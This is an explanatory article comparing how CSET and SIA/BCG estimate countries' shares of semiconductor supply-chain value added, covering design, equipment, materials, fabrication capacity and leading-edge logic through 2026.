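# National Shares of Value Added in the Semiconductor Supply Chain

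## How national shares of chip value are calculated

Semiconductor chips process, store and transmit data in phones, cars, computers and weapons. Very few are designed and made entirely in one country. An American company may design a chip using circuit blocks licensed from a European firm, a factory in Taiwan may print it with Dutch and Japanese machines, and a plant in Malaysia may package it. Firms from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China and Europe do nearly all of this work. Governments that subsidise chip factories or restrict chip exports want to know how much each place contributes.

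Two studies from early 2021 are the usual starting point. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) credited the United States with 39 percent of the value of the chip supply chain in 2019 and China with 6 percent. Their study was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) credited the United States with 38 percent and China with 9 percent. That study was a joint product of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies.

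CSET assigns all activity to the country where the company is headquartered (the headquarters basis). SIA and BCG do the same for some steps, but for others they count activity in the country where the factory is located, whoever owns it (the location basis). Readers often, and understandably, mistake a country's share of value added for its share of the industry's company headquarters, its share of the factories, or the degree to which other countries depend on it.

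### The supply chain and value added

Chip production has three stages. In design, engineers work out the circuits using electronic design automation (EDA) software and reusable design blocks, called core IP, that specialist firms license to them. In fabrication, a factory called a fab builds the circuits layer by layer on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. Machines repeatedly deposit a film of material, project a pattern onto it with light, and etch the pattern in. Fabrication involves 400 to 1,400 process steps and takes about 12 weeks. The fab buys its machines from equipment makers and its wafers, gases and chemicals from materials suppliers. In assembly, test and packaging (ATP), workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, enclose each in a protective case with electrical contacts, and check that it works.

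Some companies, called integrated device manufacturers (IDMs), do all three steps for their own chips. Others specialise. A fabless firm designs and sells chips but has no fab, so it pays a foundry to make the chips and usually a separate contractor to package them.

A firm's or segment's value added is its sales minus the cost of the inputs it buys from others. Suppose a fabless firm sells a chip for $100, having paid $40 to a foundry and $10 to a packager, and the foundry spent $15 of its $40 on tools and wafers. The fabless firm added $50, the foundry $25, the packager $10 (if it bought nothing itself) and the foundry's suppliers $15. These sum to the customer's $100. The four sets of sales sum to $165 because they count inputs more than once. The price of the wafer, for example, is included in three of them. Trade statistics overstate value even more. Varas and colleagues put world trade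 in semiconductors at $1.7 trillion in 2019, counting both exports and imports, against $412 billion of chip sales.

Both studies then apply the same formula:

country's total = sum over all segments of (segment's weight × country's share of that segment)

A segment's weight is its share of all value added in the chain. If design has a weight of 30 percent and a country's firms account for half of design, then design adds 15 percentage points to that country's share of the total. Both the weights and the countries' shares of each segment are hard to estimate, mainly because integrated device manufacturers (IDMs) do not report separately what they earn from design, fabrication and packaging.

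### CSET's weights

Khan and colleagues start with total sales of $444.5 billion in 2019 and divide them among the three production steps. Fabless firms sold $106.6 billion and IDMs $251.8 billion. The remaining $86.1 billion was optoelectronic devices, sensors and discrete components such as single transistors, whose makers the study also treats as IDMs.

The total for assembly, test, and packaging (ATP), $53.4 billion, is the revenue of packaging contractors, $28.2 billion, scaled up using an estimate that contractors do 53 percent of the world's packaging.

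Khan and colleagues estimate the value of fabrication in two parts. Foundries earned $70.0 billion, 85 percent of it from fabless firms, so fabless firms paid foundries $59.5 billion, or 56 percent of their chip sales. Khan and colleagues assume that the same ratio holds inside integrated firms, which implies $188.6 billion of fabrication from those firms' $337.9 billion of sales. The two amounts total $248.1 billion. Subtracting fabrication and assembly, testing, and packaging (ATP) from total chip sales of $444.5 billion leaves $143.0 billion for design.

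This method counts as design everything in a chip's price that did not go to a fab or a packager, including marketing and profit. A designer that can raise its prices without losing customers therefore raises its country's share of value added, even if its engineers do nothing new. Three-quarters of the fabrication figure depends on an assumed cost ratio for firms that don't publish their own. The method applies the same ratio to a maker of memory chips with a new $20 billion fab and a maker of simple analog chips with an old one.

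CSET's figure for what fabless firms pay for fabrication alone, 56 percent of sales, looks high. Varas and colleagues report that these firms had an average gross margin of 50 percent in 2016–19, which leaves 50 percent of sales to pay for both fabrication and packaging. One possible reason for the difference is that foundries also make chips for device makers that design them for their own products and never sell them separately. This work adds to foundry revenue but not to fabless sales. Whatever the reason, CSET probably gives too much weight to fabrication and too little to design.

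Khan and colleagues next subtract the sales of EDA software ($6.8 billion) and core IP ($3.9 billion) from design's $143.0 billion. They subtract equipment ($66.4 billion), wafers ($10.9 billion) and other materials ($19.0 billion) from fabrication, and equipment ($10.6 billion) and packaging materials ($16.8 billion) from ATP. Each supplier group becomes a separate segment. They lack country data for materials other than wafers, so they add those back into fabrication and ATP when they calculate national totals. This probably understates Japan's share, because Japanese firms make about 90 percent of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that fabs use to print circuits.

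The subtraction treats the tools sold in a year as if they were used up making that year's chips. A fab does use up its gases within the year, but a lithography machine prints wafers for many years. The method therefore shifts measured value from countries with fabs to countries with toolmakers when chipmakers are building heavily, and does the reverse in a slump. Tool sales are large, at about $135 billion in 2025 according to SEMI, the trade association of equipment and materials suppliers. The method also credits all of a toolmaker's sales to its home country. The most advanced lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML contain about 100,000 parts from over 5,000 suppliers, and according to Varas and colleagues, only 32 percent of those suppliers are Dutch.

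With weights and shares in hand, anyone can redo the totals. For the United States, Khan and colleagues' figures give these products:

- design: 29.8 × 47 percent = 14.0
- fabrication: 38.4 × 33 percent = 12.7
- fab equipment: 14.9 × 44 percent = 6.6
- ATP: 9.6 × 28 percent = 2.7
- EDA: 1.5 × 96 percent = 1.4
- ATP equipment: 2.4 × 23 percent = 0.6
- core IP: 0.9 × 52 percent = 0.5
- wafers: 2.5 × 0 = 0

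They sum to 38.4, and rounding in the inputs could explain the difference from the published total of 39. China's products sum to 6.0, which matches the published total, including 2.7 points from fabrication, 1.5 from design and 1.3 from ATP.

Khan and colleagues estimate the 33 percent figure for American fabrication as a weighted average of the country's shares in three groups: chip-making IDMs (weighted 53.0 percent), makers of optoelectronics, sensors and discretes (19.5 percent), and foundries (27.5 percent). They assign shares by company headquarters, so a plant that an American company runs in Asia counts as American. They caution that many US firms keep significant operations in China and elsewhere.

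### The SIA and BCG method

Varas and colleagues put value added at $290 billion on chip sales of $412 billion, while CSET divides the full value of sales among the segments of the chain. The $122 billion difference presumably went to suppliers outside the chain, such as power companies and builders, whose share CSET does not subtract. In dollars, the two studies nearly agree on design. Varas and colleagues assign it half of value added, or $145 billion, and CSET assigns it $132 billion, excluding software and core IP. They differ more on fabrication, which is about $70 billion in Varas and colleagues and $152 billion in CSET. Varas and colleagues credit equipment makers with 11 percent of value added, or $32 billion, which is half of the $64 billion in equipment sales they report. CSET counts equipment makers' sales in full.

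To calculate country shares for design, EDA and core IP, equipment, and materials, Varas and colleagues use company revenue and assign it to the country where the company is headquartered. For fabrication and ATP, they use installed capacity and assign it to the country where the plant is located. An integrated firm's design work therefore counts toward its home country and its fabs count toward the countries where they are located, so a foreign-owned fab in China adds to China's total.

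Capacity is a rough stand-in for value. It is usually measured as the number of standard-size wafers a fab can process in a month, so a wafer of the newest processors counts the same as a wafer of simple diodes. Fabs making chips on processes below 10 nanometres, the newest generations, held only 2 percent of world capacity in 2019. They surely earned much more than 2 percent of the revenue, and most of them were in Taiwan, so measuring by capacity probably understates Taiwan's share.

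The study also gives inconsistent weights. Its overview of the value chain assigns 50 percent of value added to design and 24 percent to wafer fabrication. Its breakdown by country assigns 56 percent to design (30 for logic, the chips that compute; 9 for memory; and 17 for "DAO", meaning discrete, analog and other devices such as sensors) and 19 percent to fabrication. Elsewhere, the text puts design at 53 percent. Applying the overview's weights to the country shares gives an American total of about 37 percent, so the discrepancy affects the United States less than one might expect. It would matter more for a country whose share comes mostly from fabrication.

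### Why 39 and 38 agree

The two American totals appear to confirm each other. The table below breaks each total into percentage-point contributions, calculated by multiplying the published weights by the published shares.

| Segment | CSET weight | US points, CSET | SIA/BCG weight | US points, SIA/BCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA and core IP | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Design | 29.8 | 14.0 | 56 | 29.0 |
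| Equipment | 17.3 | 7.1 | 12 | 4.9 |
| Materials (CSET: wafers only) | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Fabrication | 38.4 | 12.7 | 19 | 2.3 |
| ATP | 9.6 | 2.7 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 100 | 38.4 | 101 | 39.1 |

The two totals agree by coincidence. SIA and BCG attribute 29 percentage points of the American share to design, about twice as many as CSET does. Fabrication offsets about two-thirds of that gap, because CSET counts 13 points for American-owned fabs anywhere in the world, while SIA and BCG count only 2 for fabs in the United States. CSET's higher American figures for packaging and equipment close the rest. Because the two calculations disagree about almost every component, their similar totals do not make "38 or 39 percent" a well-established figure.

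Assigning fabrication and ATP to countries by location rather than by company headquarters lowers the U.S. share of total value and raises China's. This can be tested by replacing CSET's country shares for those two segments with SIA and BCG's location-based ones, while keeping CSET's weights and its shares for every other segment. The U.S. share of fabrication then falls from 33 percent to 12 percent and its share of ATP from 28 percent to about 2 percent, which reduces its total from 38.4 percent to 27.8 percent. China's share of fabrication rises from 7 percent to 16 percent and its share of ATP from 14 percent to 38 percent, so its total nearly doubles, from 6.0 percent to 11.8 percent.

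| | CSET, 2019 | CSET with location shares for fabrication and ATP | SIA/BCG, 2019 | SIA/BCG, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 | 28 | 38 | 38 |
| South Korea | 16 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Japan | 14 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Taiwan | 12 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Europe | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| China | 6 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Other | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Taiwan's share hardly changes, because its companies' shares of fabrication and packaging are close to the shares done on the island. Japan's share rises by about two and a half points. The large changes are for the United States, whose companies own a lot of capacity abroad, and China, where foreign companies own a lot of capacity. These figures are rough because they mix sources, using capacity shares where CSET had revenue estimates, but no plausible correction would close a gap of ten points.

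The choice of basis also affects how much the weights matter. On CSET's headquarters figures, the American share is 47 percent in design and 33 percent in fabrication, so moving ten points of weight from fabrication to design adds 1.4 percentage points to the national total. If fabrication is counted by location instead, the American share of it is 12 percent, and the same move adds 3.5 points. An error in CSET's cost ratio would therefore have a fairly small effect on its own American total and a larger one on a location-based total.

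### The 2022 update

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) repeated the SIA and BCG calculation for 2022 on the same mixed basis. The United States' share stayed at 38 percent, and the other five regions each had 11 or 12 percent.

Reading the last two columns of the table as a trend is partly justified for China. Its share of fabrication capacity rose from 16 to 24 percent, which added 1.5 points to its overall share, while its share of ATP fell from 38 to 30 percent, which subtracted half a point. South Korea's fall from 16 to 12 percent is much harder to believe. Its share of memory design rose from 59 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2022, and its share of fabrication fell from 19 to 17 percent. With the weights unchanged, those changes and a small loss in ATP explain less than half a point of the fall. The two editions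 list different data suppliers, which seems a likelier cause than a sudden decline in Korean chipmaking.

Every segment has the same weight in the 2022 breakdown as in the 2019 one, including the 17 percent for DAO design. Either the industry's structure did not change during the pandemic and the chip shortage, or BCG updated the country shares and kept the old weights. The market has since changed considerably. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports chip sales of $795.6 billion for 2025, almost twice the 2019 figure, with AI servers driving demand.

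The 2022 table is still in use. Isaacs (2025), testifying to the US Senate for SIA, relied on an SIA and BCG breakdown, and *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) reprinted the 2022 figures in June. The reprint lists Japan's share of equipment as 25 percent instead of the original 26, and the accompanying text attributes Europe's 18 percent to Japan and Japan's 25 percent to South Korea.

### Sales shares and national accounts

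SIA also publishes an annual figure for the American share of chip sales, which is much higher. According to LaRocca, US-based companies made 53.4 percent of world chip sales in 2025, or $425 billion, the highest American share since 1984. This figure assigns sales to the country where the seller is headquartered. When an American fabless firm sells a processor made by a Taiwanese foundry, the full price counts as American, including the part that went to the foundry. The 38 percent figure for 2022 measures something different, so the gap between the two figures does not represent a rise in the American share.

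A third approach uses official statistics. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) covers 2002 to 2024 and is part of the US National Science Board's indicators of science and engineering. The series defines value added as gross output minus intermediate inputs, which it lists as energy, materials and purchased services. The list excludes machines because national accountants treat them as investment. A fab's value added therefore includes the wear on its tools, which avoids the problem of charging a machine to a single year's chips. National accounts also record production where it takes place, so the series is closer to the location basis than to CSET's.

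The series uses the industry category "manufacture of electronic components and boards", number 261 in the United Nations' industrial classification. This category includes circuit boards and other components as well as chips, so it would tend to favour countries with large electronics industries. It excludes equipment makers and EDA firms. Fabless designers, which own no factories, may count as wholesalers or service businesses, depending on each country's statistical rules. Much of the activity behind the 29 points that design adds to the US share in the SIA and BCG total could therefore fall outside the series.

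## Shares by company headquarters: design, software, equipment and materials

A country's headquarters share of a segment is the segment revenue of companies based there, divided by that of all companies. It credits the home country with everything a company sells, including the work of foreign staff and the output of foreign plants. For example, Varas and colleagues estimate from public LinkedIn profiles that about 20 percent of the world's chip design engineers work in India. But companies from India and every other country outside the six main regions together made only 3 percent of design sales in 2019, according to Khan and colleagues. Similarly, the 15 largest makers of chip equipment have plants in 17 countries, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, but almost all the credit goes to the United States, Japan and Europe.

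The table gives the SIA and BCG shares, in percent, for the leading countries in each segment. Chip sales figures run to 2025, but the latest full breakdown for software, equipment and materials covers 2022.

| Segment | 2019 | 2022 | Some leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | US 67, Europe 8 | US 65, Europe 9 | Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm |
| Memory design | South Korea 59, US 29, Japan 8 | South Korea 60, US 25, Japan 7 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |
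| DAO design | US 37, Japan 24, Europe 19 | US 41, Japan 18, Europe 17 | Texas Instruments, Sony, Infineon |
| EDA and core IP | US 74, Europe 20 | US 68, Europe 25 | Synopsys, Cadence, Arm |
| Equipment | US 41, Japan 32, Europe 18 | US 47, Japan 26, Europe 18 | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Materials | Taiwan 22, Japan 19, South Korea 16, China 16 | Taiwan 28, South Korea 18, China 18, Japan 12 | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, Merck |

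The materials row is probably wrong, for reasons explained below.

### Design

Khan and colleagues measure design shares by chip sales because the company that designs a chip usually sells it. The foundry TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip company, therefore has no design share. Taiwan's 11 percent share of logic design in 2022 came from firms such as MediaTek, which designs phone processors.

American firms lead in logic. Intel and AMD design nearly all the main processors in laptops, desktops and servers, and Nvidia and AMD dominate the graphics processors that AI developers use. In memory, the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix lead in both DRAM, which holds data while a computer is running, and NAND flash, which keeps it when the power is off. The American firm Micron is their main rival. American, Japanese and European firms all have large businesses in DAO, and no country dominates it.

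A country's share of design as a whole depends on how one weights these three groups. For 2019, Khan and colleagues put the American share at 47 percent, while the SIA and BCG figures imply 52 percent. The SIA and BCG weights reflect value added, so logic accounts for more than half of design. Weighting the same national shares by sales instead (42 percent logic, 26 percent memory and 32 percent DAO) gives:

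0.42 × 67 + 0.26 × 29 + 0.32 × 37 = 47.5 percent

That almost exactly matches CSET's figure. The two studies have similar sales figures for American companies and differ only in how they weight each kind of chip.

### How the memory boom changes national shares

The mix of chips has since changed far more than the shares within each type. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit body of chip companies, compiles the industry's shipment figures. Its latest forecast puts 2026 chip sales at $1.80 trillion, including $1.02 trillion for memory, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Memory's share would be 57 percent, up from 26 percent in 2019.

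If Korean firms still have the 60 percent of memory sales that they had in 2022, memory alone gives South Korea about 16 percent of world chip sales with the 2019 mix (0.60 × 26) and about 34 percent with the 2026 mix (0.60 × 57), even with no gain in their share of the memory market. If American firms have 25 percent of memory sales and about 55 percent of all other chip sales, the same change in mix lowers their share of world sales from 47 to 38 percent.

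Sales in 2025 were close to this method's estimate for Korea but not to its estimate for the United States. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, put Samsung's share of world chip revenue in 2025 at 9.1 percent and SK Hynix's at 7.6 percent, or about 17 percent together. Memory was 27 percent of revenue that year, so the method predicts 16 percent for Korea. It predicts about 47 percent for the United States, but LaRocca reports an SIA figure of 53.4 percent.

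AI is probably the main reason for the American gap. Gartner puts sales of AI processors at more than $200 billion in 2025, and Nvidia had about 16 percent of all chip revenue. This growth has presumably raised the American share of logic well above its 2022 level. The American share in 2026 should therefore be higher than the 38 percent in the illustration, though it may still be lower than in 2025.

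National shares for all of 2026 cannot be calculated until the year ends. In February, DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology research firm, forecast that South Korea's share of sales by integrated manufacturers would approach that of the United States and that China would pass Taiwan in chip design. Early in the year, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26 in 2025 to 796B* (2026) predicted that 2026 sales would approach $1 trillion. But Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter alone, so the shift towards South Korea is probably larger than DIGITIMES expected. In September, Gartner (2026) forecast that memory would make up 54 percent of 2026 revenue. Using that forecast instead lowers the Korean figure in the illustration only slightly, to 32 percent.

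WSTS's regional sales figures measure the size of the market in each region, not the sales of companies headquartered there. For example, it forecasts sales of $666.5 billion in the Americas in 2026, or 37 percent of the world total.

Much of the memory boom comes from higher prices. WSTS expects memory revenue to rise by 345 percent in one year, far faster than manufacturers can add capacity, and Gartner cites an unexpectedly strong pricing cycle. South Korea's gain could therefore shrink quickly if prices fall. But while prices stay high, any estimate that still gives memory design its old weight of 9 percent understates South Korea's share of value added, perhaps by a lot.

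### Design software and core IP

CSET gives American firms 96 percent of EDA software in 2019, and SIA and BCG give them 74 percent of EDA and core IP together. These figures are less far apart than they look. Combining CSET's 96 percent of EDA with its 52 percent of core IP, weighted by sales in billions of dollars, gives:

(6.8 × 96 + 3.9 × 52) / 10.7 = 80 percent

So most of the gap disappears once both figures cover the same products. The remaining six points amount to about $0.6 billion. One likely cause is that Varas and colleagues use a broader segment, which includes firms that design custom chips under contract.

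In a market this small, a country's share can also depend on how a single company is classified. The three main suppliers of EDA software are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The first two are American, and the third was an American company called Mentor Graphics until the German group Siemens bought it in 2017. Khan and colleagues list it as both American and German, but they give Europe 0 percent of EDA sales, so they must have counted its revenue as American. Although the purchase moved no engineers from Oregon to Munich, counting the company by its owner's nationality would bring the American share well below 96 percent.

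Arm is even harder to assign to a country. It is headquartered in Britain and licenses the basic processor designs in most of the world's smartphones, but in 2019 it belonged to the Japanese group SoftBank. CSET gives Europe 43 percent of core IP and Japan none, so it classified Arm by headquarters. Classifying it by ownership would have made Japan a leader in core IP. When Khan and colleagues were writing, Nvidia was trying to buy Arm, and they calculated that the deal would raise the American share of core IP above 90 percent. The deal collapsed in 2022.

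Shares by company headquarters also offer no good way to divide ventures such as Arm China between countries. Chinese investors held 51 percent of Arm China, which brought in 27 percent of Arm's licensing revenue worldwide.

In the SIA and BCG figures, the American share of the combined segment fell from 74 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2022, while Europe's rose from 20 to 25 percent. Arm may have grown faster than its American rivals, or SIA and BCG may have started counting Siemens EDA as German. Neither edition breaks the segment down by company, so the fall is weak evidence that American software firms lost share.

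### Equipment

American companies have the largest share of equipment sales, but they do not lead in every type of tool. Khan and colleagues' figures for 2019 separate the tools that fabs use from those for assembly and testing:

| | Fab tools, % | Assembly and test tools, % |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 23 |
| Japan | 29 | 44 |
| Europe | 23 | 6 |
| South Korea | 2 | 9 |
| China | 1 | 9 |

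The American lead comes from machines that deposit films, etch patterns and inspect the results. Three companies, two of them American, had 70 to 80 percent of 2022 sales in deposition, and also in etching and cleaning. The leading firms in these tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. KLA, also American, leads in inspection. Japan's strengths include saws that cut wafers into chips, testing machines, and the "tracks" that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure. Japanese firms are the key suppliers of tracks for the most advanced lithography.

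Japan's share of all equipment fell from 32 to 26 percent between 2019 and 2022 in the SIA and BCG figures, while the American share rose from 41 to 47 percent. Exchange rates may explain part of this change. The yen lost about a sixth of its value against the dollar over those years, which lowers Japanese firms' sales in dollars.

Lithography is Europe's main strength. Light of a shorter wavelength can generally print finer patterns. The table uses Khan and colleagues' 2019 figures for the main types of lithography.

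| Type | Wavelength, nm | Sales, $ billion | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 | 3.1 | ASML |
| ArF immersion | 193 | 5.8 | ASML, Nikon |
| ArF dry | 193 | 0.8 | ASML, Nikon |
| KrF | 248 | 1.0 | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
| i-line | 365 | 0.7 | Canon, ASML, Nikon |

The Dutch company ASML had 87 percent of all lithography sales in 2022, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. It had 100 percent of sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete only in the older types, and Canon is strongest in the oldest. Chipmakers still need the older machines because even an advanced chip has many layers with coarser patterns. All three companies supply KrF machines, one of the older types, but the makers of the newest processors also need EUV machines, so they depend on ASML more than its share of total sales indicates.

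Counting an EUV machine as wholly Dutch leaves out most of the companies that contribute to it. Of ASML's suppliers, 32 percent are Dutch, 27 percent are in North America, 27 percent are in Asia, and 14 percent are elsewhere in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These percentages measure the number of suppliers, not the money they receive, so a bolt maker counts as much as Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors that guide the light. Trumpf, also German, supplies the powerful laser, and Edwards of Britain supplies the vacuum system.

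The light source, made by Cymer in the United States, fires the laser at droplets of molten tin, which vaporise and give off EUV light. ASML owns Cymer, so the light source counts as Dutch on a headquarters basis. But about three-quarters of its cost comes from Europe, according to Varas and colleagues, so counting it as American would also be misleading. Measuring each country's true share of the machine would require tracing the value added by each supplier and by the supplier's own suppliers, which neither CSET nor SIA and BCG attempted.

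SEMI publishes quarterly equipment sales grouped by the buyer's region rather than the toolmaker's headquarters. The difference matters most for China. In Varadarajan and colleagues' figures, Chinese buyers accounted for 20 percent of world spending on equipment, while Chinese toolmakers had about 3 percent of sales.

### Materials

Fabs and packaging plants use hundreds of materials, and different countries lead in different ones. Japan is strongest in wafers and photoresists. In 2019, Japanese firms, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, had 56 percent of the wafer market, followed by firms from Taiwan with 16 percent, Europe with 14 percent and South Korea with 10 percent. No major wafer producer has its headquarters in the United States, although foreign companies make wafers there. The Taiwanese company GlobalWafers, for example, is building a wafer plant in Texas to supply TSMC, Intel, Samsung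 and Texas Instruments, and on a headquarters basis the plant's sales will count for Taiwan.

The photoresist market is smaller, at $3.3 billion, but Japan's lead is greater. Japanese firms, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, hold 90 percent of the market, and American and South Korean firms hold most of the rest.

European and American companies are stronger in gases and liquid chemicals. Merck of Germany, Air Products of the United States and Air Liquide of France lead the market for electronic gases, which was worth about $6 billion. Five firms hold more than 60 percent of the market for wet chemicals, the acids and solvents that etch and clean wafers. Three of them are American, one is German and one is Japanese. American firms also lead in the pads and slurries that polish wafers flat.

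Revenue figures leave out much of the production of some materials. Photomasks are the patterned plates that lithography machines shine light through. In 2017, chipmakers' own mask shops had 65 percent of the photomask market, so national shares based on the sales of independent mask makers cover only about a third of production.

Packaging materials include the metal frames, fine wires and resins that connect and protect a chip. The largest category is substrates, the small circuit boards that link a chip to the rest of a device. Khan and colleagues say Japan leads in packaging materials overall. In substrates, the Japanese firms Ibiden and Shinko compete with Nan Ya of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea.

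Given these strengths, the 12 percent of materials that SIA and BCG assign to Japan for 2022 is surprisingly low. Varadarajan and colleagues label the figure as a share of company revenue by headquarters, but it does not fit their own market data. Wafers and photoresists made up $19.5 billion of the $64 billion materials market that year. Even if Japanese firms had only 56 percent of the two combined, which ignores their much higher share of photoresists, their sales would be $10.9 billion, or 17 percent of the whole market, without counting Japanese gases, chemicals or substrates. For 12 percent to be right, Japanese firms would have had to lose a large part of their wafer business in three years.

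The paper also contradicts itself. One passage says that companies from China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea lead in materials, and another says that most leading materials companies come from Japan, the United States and the EU. I think the figures show where customers bought materials, not which companies sold them.

 That would explain why Taiwan, which has many fabs and packaging plants but few large materials companies, comes first with 28 percent.

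The error, if it is one, has a limited effect on Japan's total because materials make up only 5 percent of the SIA and BCG calculation. Raising Japan's share of materials from 12 to 50 percent would raise its share of the whole chain from 12 to about 14 percent.

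## Shares by factory location: wafer fabrication, memory and packaging

American companies made about half of the world's chip sales in 2022, but the United States had only 10 percent of the world's capacity to fabricate chips. Analysts measure capacity in wafers per month, converting wafers of different diameters to a common size by area. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so a capacity of 90,000 of the smaller wafers per month is equivalent to 40,000 of the larger.

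Capacity shares give little weight to the newest chips because every wafer of a given size counts equally. Varadarajan and colleagues put American capacity in 2022 at 1.12 million 300 mm wafer equivalents a month, which implies about 11 million for the world. TSMC has raised its target for 3-nanometre capacity to 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC. That target is about 1.5 percent of the 2022 world total, yet those wafers include some of the most valuable processors on the market.

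### Capacity from 1990 to 2032

The table gives national shares of world fabrication capacity, in percent, from SIA and BCG. The 2019 column comes from the earlier edition of their report and may use slightly different cutoffs.

| | 1990 | 2019 | 2022 | 2032 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Europe | 44 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Japan | 19 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| South Korea | 0 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
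| Taiwan | 0 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 0 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The 1990 column covers very little of the industry, although the American fall from 37 percent is one of the most quoted statistics in chip policy. The historical series leaves out fabs that process fewer than 5,000 wafers a month and wafers smaller than 200 mm, which almost every fab used in 1990. *200mm Fabs Awaken* (McLellan, 2016) dates the first 200 mm fabs to a pilot project by IBM and Siemens that year, and Semiconductor Digest notes that other companies followed IBM after a delay. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Process Technology* also places the move to 200 mm in the early 1990s.

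Production data from the time look very different. *Semiconductors* (Malison 1993), a study for the US International Trade Commission, measured output value by factory location. The American share fell from 34 percent in 1986 to 29 percent in 1992, and Europe's fell from 11 to 10 percent. Japan had 35 percent in 1992 and the rest of the world 27 percent. Value and capacity shares can differ, but hardly enough to explain a European share of 44 percent in one source and about 10 percent in the other, or a South Korean share of zero when Samsung was already a large memory maker.

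Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology that leaving out small wafers significantly influenced the 1990s shares, but they write in an endnote that including them gives "substantially equivalent historical trends". That may be true for the United States, whose share fell a long way on either measure, though probably from nearer 30 percent than 37, but it cannot be true for Europe.

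Other publications omit the caveat. *Applied Economics in US Manufacturing*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives 37 percent for 1990 and 12 percent for 2020 as shares of "global production capacity". SIA's *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020) labels the same figures "300 mm manufacturing capacity". SIA presumably meant 300 mm equivalents, since the first 300 mm fabs opened years after 1990.

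The more recent decline in the American share reflects faster building elsewhere. Between 2012 and 2022, capacity grew by 11 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China.

### Leading-edge logic

Taiwan's share is much higher in the newest processes. These are SIA and BCG's shares of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, in percent:

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2032 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
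| Taiwan | 92 | 69 | 47 |
| South Korea | 8 | 31 | 9 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Europe | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| China and others | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Simple arithmetic casts doubt on whether the drop from 92 to 69 percent reflects rapid diversification. If Taiwan had 92 units of capacity in 2019 and South Korea had 8, South Korea would have needed 41 units by 2022 to reach a 31 percent share, about five times what it had, even if Taiwan had added nothing. If Taiwan had doubled its capacity, South Korea would have needed a tenfold increase. TSMC expanded in those years and began making 5-nanometre chips in 2020. Samsung also opened new lines, but probably not on the scale required.

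Varadarajan and colleagues do not explain the drop, but a change in counting probably accounts for much of it. Samsung's 8-nanometre process is a refinement of its 10-nanometre one, and moving it into the "below 10" group would raise South Korea's share without any new construction.

Varas and colleagues explain that a process's nanometre label no longer measures any part of the transistor. In 2021 Intel renamed its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7". Intel was making chips with this process in the United States in 2022, so the American share for that year is zero only if the process is classified by its old name.

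The forecast fall from 69 to 47 percent is better supported, because companies are building advanced fabs outside Taiwan. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024 and plans 3-nanometre production at a second fab there for 2027. Intel makes chips on its newest process, 18A, at another Arizona site. Samsung scheduled its 2-nanometre fab in Taylor, Texas, to start up in 2026, with Tesla as a major customer.

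Intel's progress has briefly put American production at the front. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) classes Intel's Panther Lake processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600, which was made in South Korea, as 2-nanometre devices. Both reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights expected the first device with a 2-nanometre TSMC chip in the third quarter.

Varadarajan and colleagues' forecast of a 28 percent American share in 2032 counts all chips made on processes below 10 nanometres, although they expect "leading edge" to mean processes newer than 3 nanometres by 2030. The 28 percent is therefore not a forecast of the American share of the newest chips. TSMC's current Arizona output, already two generations behind its best process in Taiwan, would still count in full.

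World foundry revenue has meanwhile become more concentrated in TSMC. The research firm TrendForce estimated the company's share at 64.9 percent in the third quarter of 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024) and 71 percent a year later (TrendForce, 2025). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 72.5 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, China's largest foundry (TrendForce, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026).

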